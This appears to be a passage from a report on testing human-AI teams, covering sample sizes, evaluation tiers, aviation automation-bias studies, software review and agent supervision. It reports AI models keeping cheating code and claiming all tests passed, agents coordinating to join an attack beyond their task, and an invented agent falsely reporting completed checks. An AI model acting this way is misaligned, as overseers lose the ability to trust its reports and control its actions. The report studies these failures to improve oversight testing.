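Showing each doctor more errors reduces the number of doctors needed, but only up to a point. If ρ is 0.2, the test needs at least 120 doctors however many errors each one sees. Showing more errors also makes the AI look less reliable than the real product. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of ρ, so it is safer to budget for a range of values.

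Results vary between scenarios as well as between doctors. If the stop rate has a standard deviation of 15 points across scenarios, a test with six scenarios has a margin of error of about 12 points from the choice of scenarios alone, even with thousands of doctors. With 40 scenarios, that margin falls to about 5 points. Cusacovich and colleagues used 40 cases and a statistical model that accounted for differences among doctors and among cases. A hospital with money for 300 doctors and six scenarios would usually do better with fewer doctors and more scenarios.

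Testers who rely on the product's own errors can't choose how many they get. In the Madrid study, doctors saw a wrong main suggestion in only 51 consultations, so the interval for how often their diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion was wide, from 43% to 70%.

Comparisons need larger samples than single estimates. If the stop rate is 83% with one screen design and 73% with another, testers need about 265 responses to unsafe advice with each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, before any adjustment for clustering.

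A test in which nobody makes a mistake is easy to overrate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the "rule of three":

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

If doctors had stopped all 76 unsafe recommendations, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 4%. If each doctor's two responses always matched, they would count as only 38 independent trials, and the rate could have been as high as about 8%. To show that users miss fewer than 1% of errors, a test needs about 300 independent trials with no misses. Most hospitals can't run enough trials to demonstrate very low failure rates, so they need a second safeguard, such as a hard limit on doses, for errors that must not be missed.

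### Choosing among three tiers

Because tests with people are slow and expensive, Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation. The first is model-only testing, which is fast and cheap and screens for basic ability. The second uses substitutes for team tests, such as AI systems that play the users, so that developers can try many designs. Kulveit and colleagues would reserve the third, tests with real participants, for systems close to deployment and for measuring team performance in fields where nobody has tested it before.

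The second use of the third tier is easy to overlook, but the second tier depends on it, because developers need results from people to check whether a substitute behaves as people do.

The third tier ranges from written cases to a working ward, and costs vary greatly across that range. Evidence from training suggests that the most lifelike equipment is often not worth its price. Zendejas and colleagues found five studies that compared expensive, realistic simulators with cheap ones, and most concluded that trainees learned about as much from the cheap ones. In one of them, 30 trainees practised guiding a breathing tube into place on either a $100,000 simulator or a $20 model. Those who used the $20 model did slightly better afterwards. In another study, learners who trained on a realistic mannequin did gain better skills, but the training cost €1,320 per learner instead of €392.

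Realism is worth paying for when it could change the test's result. Testers can compare two wordings of a warning on a computer screen. They need a simulation suite with an actor to find out whether a nurse's objection changes a doctor's mind, and a real ward to find out whether anyone hears an alert.

Three questions can settle most choices of tier:

1. What is the worst harm if a user follows a wrong output, or gets no warning?
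2. Would someone have time to notice and undo the mistake?
3. What has changed since the last test with real people: only the model, or also the screen, the timing, the users or what the AI is allowed to do?

| Worst harm | Time to undo it? | What has changed | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Yes | Anything | Model-only test, with substitutes to look for obvious problems |
| Serious | Yes | Only the model | Model-only comparison of old and new versions, then a small screen test of new errors |
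| Serious | Yes | Screen, timing, users or powers, or no earlier test | Screen test with real users |
| Serious | No | Only the model | The same comparison, then a partial retest in the original setting |
| Serious | No | Screen, timing, users or powers, or no earlier test | Suite test, followed by in situ simulation before launch |

A tool that drafts letters belongs in the first row if its user reads every letter before sending it. An AI that recommends vasopressor doses belongs in the last row, because a wrong dose can harm a patient within minutes. A tool that could cause minor but irreversible harm to many people warrants a screen test.

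### AI-played patients, computer models of doctors and AI-played users

An AI-played patient replaces the actor but keeps the real doctor, so it is the least risky of the substitutes. It assumes that the AI reveals as much as a patient would and no more. Cusacovich and colleagues checked their transcripts for places where the AI strayed from its role, such as by leaking the diagnosis or being too helpful, and flagged 16 of the 260 consultations. Excluding them raised the assistant's benefit only slightly, from 12.3 to 13.2 percentage points.

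That check shows that the AI mostly followed its instructions, but not that it behaved like a patient. Real patients ramble, forget things and leave out embarrassing details. The simulated patient and the diagnostic assistant also both ran on versions of GPT-4o, so the patient may have described symptoms in words that were unusually easy for the assistant to interpret. Testers can reduce this risk by using a different company's model for the patient and having actors play a sample of the same cases.

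Computer models of doctors' decisions replace the people under test with formulas. In *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, Hofmann (2026) simulated 27 kinds of doctor, one for each combination of low, medium or high (0.3, 0.6 or 0.9) competence, certainty and trust in AI. Each simulated doctor picks one of two answers and may then switch out of self-doubt. If the AI disagrees, the doctor follows it with a probability equal to their trust. An AI that was right 60% of the time improved the decisions of 22 of the 27 kinds of doctor.

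The largest gains came from the odd assumption that a doctor with high competence and low certainty is right 90% of the time at first, but then reverses 70% of all decisions. Such a doctor ends up right only 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), which is worse than tossing a coin. Nearly any AI would help, but few such doctors exist. In another version, the AI reports an average confidence of 0.8 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. A doctor with medium trust then follows right advice about 69% of the time and wrong advice about 10%. The simulated doctors reject errors because Hofmann gave them an AI whose confidence is much lower when it is wrong. Hofmann acknowledges that real systems may be less well calibrated.

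Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, started from data on real people, but they weren't nurses. Tajima fitted the model to nine data points from experiments in which online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The effects of clinical experience and task difficulty are assumptions. The model then calculates:

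error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

In the model, the AI must be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% when a novice nurse has a complex task. The model predicts reliance of about 94% at that accuracy, but this figure isn't based on observations of nurses. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative, and a hospital shouldn't use them as a standard.

The equation also assumes that people rely on wrong advice as often as on right advice. The basic version of Hofmann's model assumes the same whenever the doctor and the AI disagree. But the intensive care doctors stopped unsafe recommendations far more often than safe ones. A team test mainly measures how well people can tell bad advice from good, and testers can't get that from either model. Such models are still useful for planning, because testers can vary the inputs to see which unknown matters most and spend their money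 on measuring it.

AI-played users are more flexible, because a language model can read the same screen as a person and respond in words. But using them assumes that the model accepts, doubts and misreads advice as people do. Kulveit and colleagues, who favour developing such users, think that current ones probably show too little bias, tiredness and emotion, and vary less than real people. They would use AI-played users for quick screening but not in place of real participants. The British study of chatbots for the public supports this caution, because its AI-played patients did much better than real people and their scores didn't show which scenarios people would find hard.

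Testers could correct for AI-played users that outperformed real people by the same amount in every scenario. But if AI-played users struggle with different scenarios than real people do, a developer who redesigns a product around the AI's mistakes may fix the wrong things. Before relying on AI-played users, testers can use them to repeat an experiment already run with real people and compare the results case by case. For the intensive care cases, a good substitute would stop safe and unsafe doses about as often as the doctors did, and hesitate over the same patients.

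### What regulators ask for

American rules come closest to requiring a team test. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to test devices with representative users before selling them if mistakes in using them could cause serious harm. It recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users, such as nurses and patients. The agency says participants should use the final design and receive training similar to that of real users.

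Fifteen participants are enough to find common problems but not to measure how often they occur. A problem that affects 10% of users has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 participants. But if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. A manufacturer can therefore test the recommended number of people without learning how often users would follow wrong advice from the AI. The guidance covers devices in general, so it is up to testers to include cases in which the AI is wrong.

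The human oversight article of the EU's AI Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't specify how many participants a test needs or what rate of missed errors is acceptable. As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to apply from August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as emergency patient triage, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the current legal text for the date that applies to their product.

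### Retesting after a model update

A test of a human-AI team can be out of date by the time its results are published. Cusacovich and colleagues tested a fixed version of their assistant in April and May 2025, but the results did not appear until September 2026. Repeating the whole test after every update would cost too much and is often unnecessary.

An update always changes how often the AI is wrong, which testers can measure again cheaply without users. It may also change how often people catch those errors. In an invented example, the old version is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases and users catch 60% of its errors, so 20 get through. The new version is wrong on 40 cases. Fifteen of those errors are old, and users still catch 60% of them, so 6 get through. The other 25 are new. If users catch only 20% of those, 20 get through, and the total rises to 26 even though the model is more accurate.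 The update reduces the number of errors that get through only if users catch more than 44% of the new ones.

A partial retest can therefore focus on the new errors. If 20 users each see two and catch 24 of the 40, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 75%. The lower end of that interval is barely above the break-even point. A modest correlation between each user's two responses (ρ = 0.2) would widen the interval enough to include the break-even point, so the testers would need more users before approving the update.

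To choose scenarios, testers should run both versions on the same large set of cases and take some from each of these groups:

- New errors, starting with the most harmful. These should make up most of the retest.
- Old errors that remain, using scenarios from the first test. If users now catch fewer of them, people may have become less careful because the AI is better.
- Errors that the update has fixed. Experienced users may go on overriding the AI where it used to be wrong.
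- Answers that are the same but come with different wording, confidence or explanations.
- Warnings that the old version gave and the new one doesn't.

Participants should include people who have worked with the old version, because only they have habits that the update can disrupt. New users are also worth including if the hospital expects to hire or train many.

A full retest is necessary when the screen changes substantially, when a different group of staff starts using the product, or when the AI begins to carry out actions it previously only recommended. The FDA lets manufacturers of AI devices seek advance approval for specified changes and the checks they will run after each one. A partial retest with users could be one of those checks. Hospitals can ask for similar terms when they buy a product. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the underlying model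 and to provide access to both versions for long enough to compare them.

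## Applying the method outside medicine

Medicine borrowed simulated emergencies from aviation, where researchers were also early to deliberately put errors in automated advice. Their experiments date from the 1990s, when the automation followed fixed rules, but they included comparisons that many newer medical experiments lack.

### A false fire warning in the cockpit

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated trips in "glass cockpits", where screens replace most of the dials. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots of five signs of an engine fire besides a warning message on the engine display. On flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the display showed a false fire warning. Virtually all of the pilots still shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today (2000). In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was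 not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

The pilots described shutting down the engine as the riskier choice, which is evidence that they didn't do it out of caution. Caution could have justified it, because the displays resembled those of a Boeing 747-400, which has four engines, and losing one is much less dangerous than ignoring a real fire.

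Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that some pilots also justified the shutdown by recalling several other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. An experimenter who relied on interviews would have concluded that the pilots had checked for other signs of fire. This is a strong reason to record what was on the screen and what people did before asking them to explain their actions.

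In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, when the researchers tried to make pilots feel accountable, performance did not change significantly. Careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. If so, telling staff they are responsible for an AI's mistakes would achieve little.

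The false-fire flights had no comparison group without the automation, but Aviation Today cites another experiment that had one. In that experiment, 25% of pilots with a traditional paper checklist shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the fault automatically.

### What an unreliable aid costs and what it gains

Skitka made a fuller comparison with 80 students and a much simpler simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

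| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Right responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Right responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without it, and they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, yet they did better overall. Their accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher on events the aid handled correctly and about 52 points lower on the rest. If those differences stayed the same, the aid would stop improving overall accuracy once it mishandled about one event in five.

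The students trusted the aid less than its accuracy warranted, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. On average, they thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Half of the crews had a second member, half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and a third learned beforehand that they must check each instruction. None of these measures reduced errors. The second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so an undistracted colleague might have helped more.

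Teaching students about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, partly helped. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they had heard the explanation shortly before the test, and it didn't reduce omission errors, so training people to question advice doesn't seem to help them notice when advice is missing.

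### Line-oriented flight training and what clinical AI could borrow

Airlines train pilots on whole simulated trips as well as isolated emergencies. In line-oriented flight training, a crew flies a trip in real time, from preparation to landing. Problems arise along the way, the instructor lets the crew deal with them without interrupting, and everyone discusses the flight afterwards. Because nobody announces that the left engine has failed, as an instructor might at the start of a drill, the crew has to notice that something is wrong, decide who will handle it and keep flying.

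The training is part of crew resource management, which airlines developed after accidents that investigators blamed on the crew. Shively, Lachter and colleagues note that the idea of the crew later expanded to include cabin and ground staff. Treating an AI as another resource the crew must use well is a natural extension.

The "flight rules" paper by Ong and colleagues, whose authors include members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, would bring several aviation habits into clinical AI. Besides simulations in which the AI fails, they propose:

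- Unannounced breaks from the AI, to see whether staff can still work safely without it.
- A minimum amount of unaided practice, with clinicians' results on those cases serving as a baseline.
- Structured discussions in which clinicians go back over decisions they made with AI.
- A habit of stepping down the automation. Pilots who no longer understand what the system is doing reduce its level step by step, or switch it off, until they do.

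Some evidence supports breaks and unaided practice. Ong and colleagues cite research on endoscopists who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. After the AI was removed, their rate of finding adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 6 percentage points lower. A simulation that always includes the AI would not reveal this loss.

Their suggestion that hospitals monitor how often clinicians agree with the AI is weaker, because agreement rates are as ambiguous as override rates.

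Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with aviation has limits, because patients aren't standardised as aircraft are and aviation has stronger central oversight. Older cockpit automation also has stated limits, such as the maximum crosswind in which pilots may use an automatic landing system. A language model has no such boundary and can give wrong answers in a confident tone, so testers can't simply stage the conditions in which it is known to fail. Even in aviation, training doesn't always carry over to real flights. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a simulator study by Casner, Geven and Williams of emergency training, which was prompted by crashes in which pilots had not applied skills they had learned.

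### Defence: strong arguments and too few operators

Military testers make much the same case for testing teams as hospitals do. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue that making an AI more reliable can make its team less reliable. They add that the defence community generally doesn't test the common assumption that operators will correct the AI's errors.

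The main measurement problem is the small number of human participants. Testers usually run an AI through an enormous number of cases, but Helmer and colleagues expect to get tens of participants at best. If 30 operators each faced one planted error and all caught it, the true rate of missed errors could still be about 10%. Computer models of the operators would help, but nobody can yet build validated ones. Testing also tends to come late in development, when the system is difficult to change, and has to be repeated when the setting changes, possibly in the middle of an operation.

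People disagree about what such a test should include. At the 2024 conference session that the paper summarises, more than half of the audience agreed that human-centred testing means trying a system with its operators in the intended conditions. But more people disagreed than agreed that it includes measuring human performance. Only about a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing, so the poll reflects the views of the policymakers and lawyers who will use the test results more than those of testers.

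Researchers who don't have access to soldiers and classified systems often use games. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) looked for an existing testbed after several researchers they surveyed advised against building a new one (*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*). The candidates included *Blocks World for Teams*, versions of the cooking game *Overcooked! 2*, the role-playing game *Neverwinter Nights*, and two testbeds built in *Minecraft* for a US defence research programme.

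Testbeds differ in how much team members depend on each other, how sophisticated the AI agents can be, and how closely the task resembles the real one. Dependence ranges from people working separately and adding up their results to a team that has to diagnose and solve each problem together. A cooking game can score high on dependence, because one player can't serve soup until another has chopped the onions, but low on resemblance to military work. It is therefore reasonable to use the game to study how people coordinate with an agent, but it is poorly suited to estimating how many false targets an operator will approve, because nothing in the game resembles that decision or its consequences.

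This gap is common. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey with co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory, cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems. Most of the studies took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real operations. Nine of the 12 earlier surveys that Chen and colleagues compared with their own didn't discuss testbeds.

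### Software: what a productivity trial leaves out

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known experiment on how AI affects programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

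That result is out of date because it concerns tools from early 2025. In February 2026 METR reported that its follow-up suggested AI sped developers up, but that the estimate was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld tasks they might have had to do without it. Any test with an unaided group may have this problem as AI becomes routine. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is now more relevant than the 19% figure, because it is a reason not to rely on what users report.

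A trial of this kind measures how long the work takes, but much of the harm from a fault comes later. In an invented example, a task takes a developer 100 minutes alone and 80 with AI. The AI's code has a serious fault 10% of the time, and the developer misses half of these. Each missed fault takes six hours to repair. The developer's own code has such a fault 2% of the time.

| | Alone | With AI |
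|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 100 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Serious faults that get through | 2% | 5% |
| Average repair time per task | 7 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Total | 107 minutes | 98 minutes |

More than half of the apparent saving disappears. If the developer missed all the AI's faults, the total with AI would be 116 minutes, longer than without it. Whether the AI saves time therefore depends on the share of faults the developer misses, which a trial that only times the work doesn't measure.

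Testers can measure how well developers catch faults in AI-written code by giving them changes to review, some of which contain a known fault. Real mistakes by the same AI are better than invented ones, as the chapter on planting errors explains. The fault should also pass the project's automatic tests, since otherwise those tests could catch it without the reviewer. Testers then record whether the developer finds the fault before accepting the change, how long the review takes, and how much sound code the developer rejects or rewrites. A group that writes the same feature without AI shows how many faults would have occurred anyway.

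Software is in some ways easier to test than medicine. A hidden test can prove that a fault exists, so no panel of experts has to agree on it. The simulation can also use the real task, reviewing a change on a screen, and nobody is harmed if the organisers remove the planted fault before release. But hidden tests cover only some faults, and whether a design will be hard to maintain in two years is as much a matter of opinion as many treatment decisions.

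Another AI could do the review. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu et al., 2026) tested something close to this by having models take over work in which a weaker model had cheated. The leading models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the finished code still contained the cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the earlier model had added a line to satisfy a faulty test. It described the test as a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

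Showing the new model exactly what had changed reduced the number of runs in which edited tests survived from 17 of 18 to 1, but code written to give a special answer for one test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22. These are small numbers, but both kinds of cheat would make good planted faults for testing human reviewers. If people find edited tests easily and miss special-cased code, as the models did, adding an AI reviewer would give little extra protection.

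### Supervising an agent over many steps

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, sending messages and making payments. Depending on the product, the user approves actions beforehand, interrupts the agent while it works or audits the result afterwards, instead of judging one recommendation.

Harm can build up over several steps that each look acceptable, or come from steps the user never sees. Wu and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with one another. The agents then joined an attack on the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, even though they had recognised it was outside their task. A supervisor asked only about individual commands might have had trouble seeing that they were leading to an attack.

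Experiments on how people check single answers suggest how hard supervision is. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 online participants difficult questions with two possible answers, which GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues also cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued for an assigned answer that was often wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate. GPT-4 is now an old model, and answering a question is simpler than managing a long task, but neither fact suggests that supervising a more capable agent will be easier.

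This invented scenario adapts the earlier measures to an agent. An accounts clerk asks an agent to process 30 invoices, and the agent requests approval 12 times. At request 5, it asks to update a supplier's details from a new invoice, which includes a different bank account. The invoice is fraudulent, and company rules require a phone call to the supplier before any change of account. At request 9, the agent asks to pay that supplier. In its final report, the agent states that every invoice matched an order, though it skipped the check on two of them.

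| Measure | Meaning for an agent | In this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Approving a harmful action that the person would or could have avoided alone | The clerk approves the new account without phoning |
| Underreliance | Refusing or interrupting a sound action | The clerk blocks a normal payment |
| Omission error | Missing a fault that the agent never raised | The clerk accepts the report without noticing the skipped checks |
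| Time to detection | Steps taken and harm done before the person intervenes | The clerk notices after the payment has gone |
| Recovery | Undoing what the agent has already done | The clerk restores the old account and tries to recall the money |

Suppose 40 clerks do this task. Ten refuse request 5, six more refuse request 9, and the other 24 pay the fraudster. The clerks also refuse eight harmless requests. In total, they approve 456 of 480 requests, or 95%. Although 60% of the clerks pay the fraudster, a reliable agent with attentive users could produce the same approval rate. If 30% of clerks who process the invoices themselves also pay the fraudster, the agent accounts for the other 30 percentage points.

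Approval rates, like override rates for hospital alerts, can reflect habit. Doctors who are tired of alerts dismiss them, while users who are tired of an agent's requests approve them, because that is the click that lets work continue. Testers should therefore place the harmful request early for some participants and late for others. If participants catch it at request 3 but not at request 11, the number of requests may be part of the problem, and asking for approval more often could make the agent less safe.

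Testers can also use the same faulty run to compare forms of supervision. One group approves each action, another watches and can interrupt, and a third audits the run afterward using only the final report and the log. The auditors may find more faults because they can see the whole sequence, but by then the payment has been made. Testers should therefore score both the faults each group finds and the harm that remains.

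An agent's actions are harder to script than a recommended dose, because every intervention changes what should happen next. Wu and colleagues solved a similar problem with a branching script. Their scripted teammate uses only fixed lines. Language models label each reply it receives, for example as complying, challenging or hedging, and the label determines the next line. Testers could reverse the roles and script the agent while a person responds freely. The labels need checking, though. Two of the labelling models agreed on 81% of messages, and in a sample of 40 messages, people chose the same label as the models 82.5% of the time.

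### A benchmark for AI teammates with no people in it

The branching script comes from the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which Wu and colleagues published in November 2026. It scores how well a model works in a team, using 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems. Each model does a task alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and then in a team where a scripted teammate causes a problem. The score counts only tasks the model can solve alone, so that a low score reflects poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability.

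All 18 models scored lower once the teammate caused trouble, by 20 to 47 percentage points. Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning had the best score, 82.2 out of 100. The leading models nearly always refused unsafe shortcuts and reported misconduct, but they reached the best deal for the team in only 14% of conflicts. The deals they accepted were still worth 95% of the best possible total on average.

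Models also often failed to take needed action unless someone asked. In 88% of these failures, they showed no sign of noticing the need. Three leading models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet simulated workday and 72% on a busy one. Models with nearly the same general ability differed by up to 11 points on the benchmark, which supports measuring teamwork separately.

But the other teammates are scripts or language models, so the benchmark tests only the AI's side of the team. A model passes a safety task by refusing a dangerous shortcut and explaining the risk, but a surgeon in a real operating theatre might ignore the warning. A model might also ask so many questions that a tired colleague stops answering, or be so agreeable that people stop checking its work. The benchmark also can't show whether a person would catch the model's errors.

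Wu and colleagues compared models with people only indirectly, using published studies behind six of the tasks. On three of these tasks, every model that could solve the task alone succeeded every time, while the people in the studies did not. The comparisons are loose, however. In one source study, 79% of 1,013 nurses and doctors said they would speak up if a doctor pushed for a spinal puncture without a recent blood count, but the false-fire pilots show that such answers can differ widely from behaviour. In the negotiations, only 1 of 13 human pairs reached the best joint deal, but those people were bargaining for themselves, while the models' goal was the best deal for both sides.

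The benchmark is most useful for choosing which models are worth testing with people. Even that use requires evidence that its scores predict how much a model adds to a team. Wu and colleagues accept that this remains to be shown, even for teams made up only of agents.

### What transfers to other kinds of work

Planting errors, recording how people respond and comparing their performance with that of an unaided group should work in almost any job. Knowing which errors to plant and whom to test is harder outside medicine and aviation, because other fields have less of this knowledge already available.

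| | Medicine and aviation | Defence | Software | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Licensed, with known training | Trained, but few are available | From beginners to experts | Almost anyone |
| Standard for an error | Guidelines, procedures and expert panels | Orders and rules, some of them secret | Tests and specifications, for some faults | Often only local custom |
| Situations to stage | Known emergencies | Known missions, but opponents adapt | Past failures and known types of bug | Past mistakes, if anyone recorded them |
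| Chance to undo harm | Often small | Often small | Usually good before release | Varies widely |

Because doctors are licensed, testers can define the population they are studying, and a result from intensive care doctors applies, with some caution, to other intensive care doctors. But outside medicine, a group such as "people who use AI to write reports" includes lawyers, trainees and people working in a second language, and the average result may not describe any of them. Testers should choose one job in one organisation and report results for experienced and inexperienced users separately.

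Without standard procedures, it is also harder to prove that the AI made an error. Paying an unverified account breaks a clear rule, but leaving a doubtful figure out of a report may be careless or a sensible way to keep it brief. A panel of experienced employees can judge such cases in place of the medical specialists. If half of them would also have left the figure out, the omission isn't a fair error to plant. No panel is needed when the outcome is clearly wrong, such as when money goes to the wrong account or a confidential file is sent to a customer.

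The lack of known emergencies is the hardest gap to fill. Hospitals and airlines already know to rehearse cardiac arrests and engine failures before introducing an AI, but most offices keep no list of their most serious failures. They can start one from complaints, corrected invoices, near misses and the logs of their own agents, then turn the most harmful cases into scenarios. This will miss failures that have never happened, including new ones that an agent makes possible. To find those, the organisers can review everything the agent has permission to do and identify which single action, or short series of actions, would be hardest to undo.
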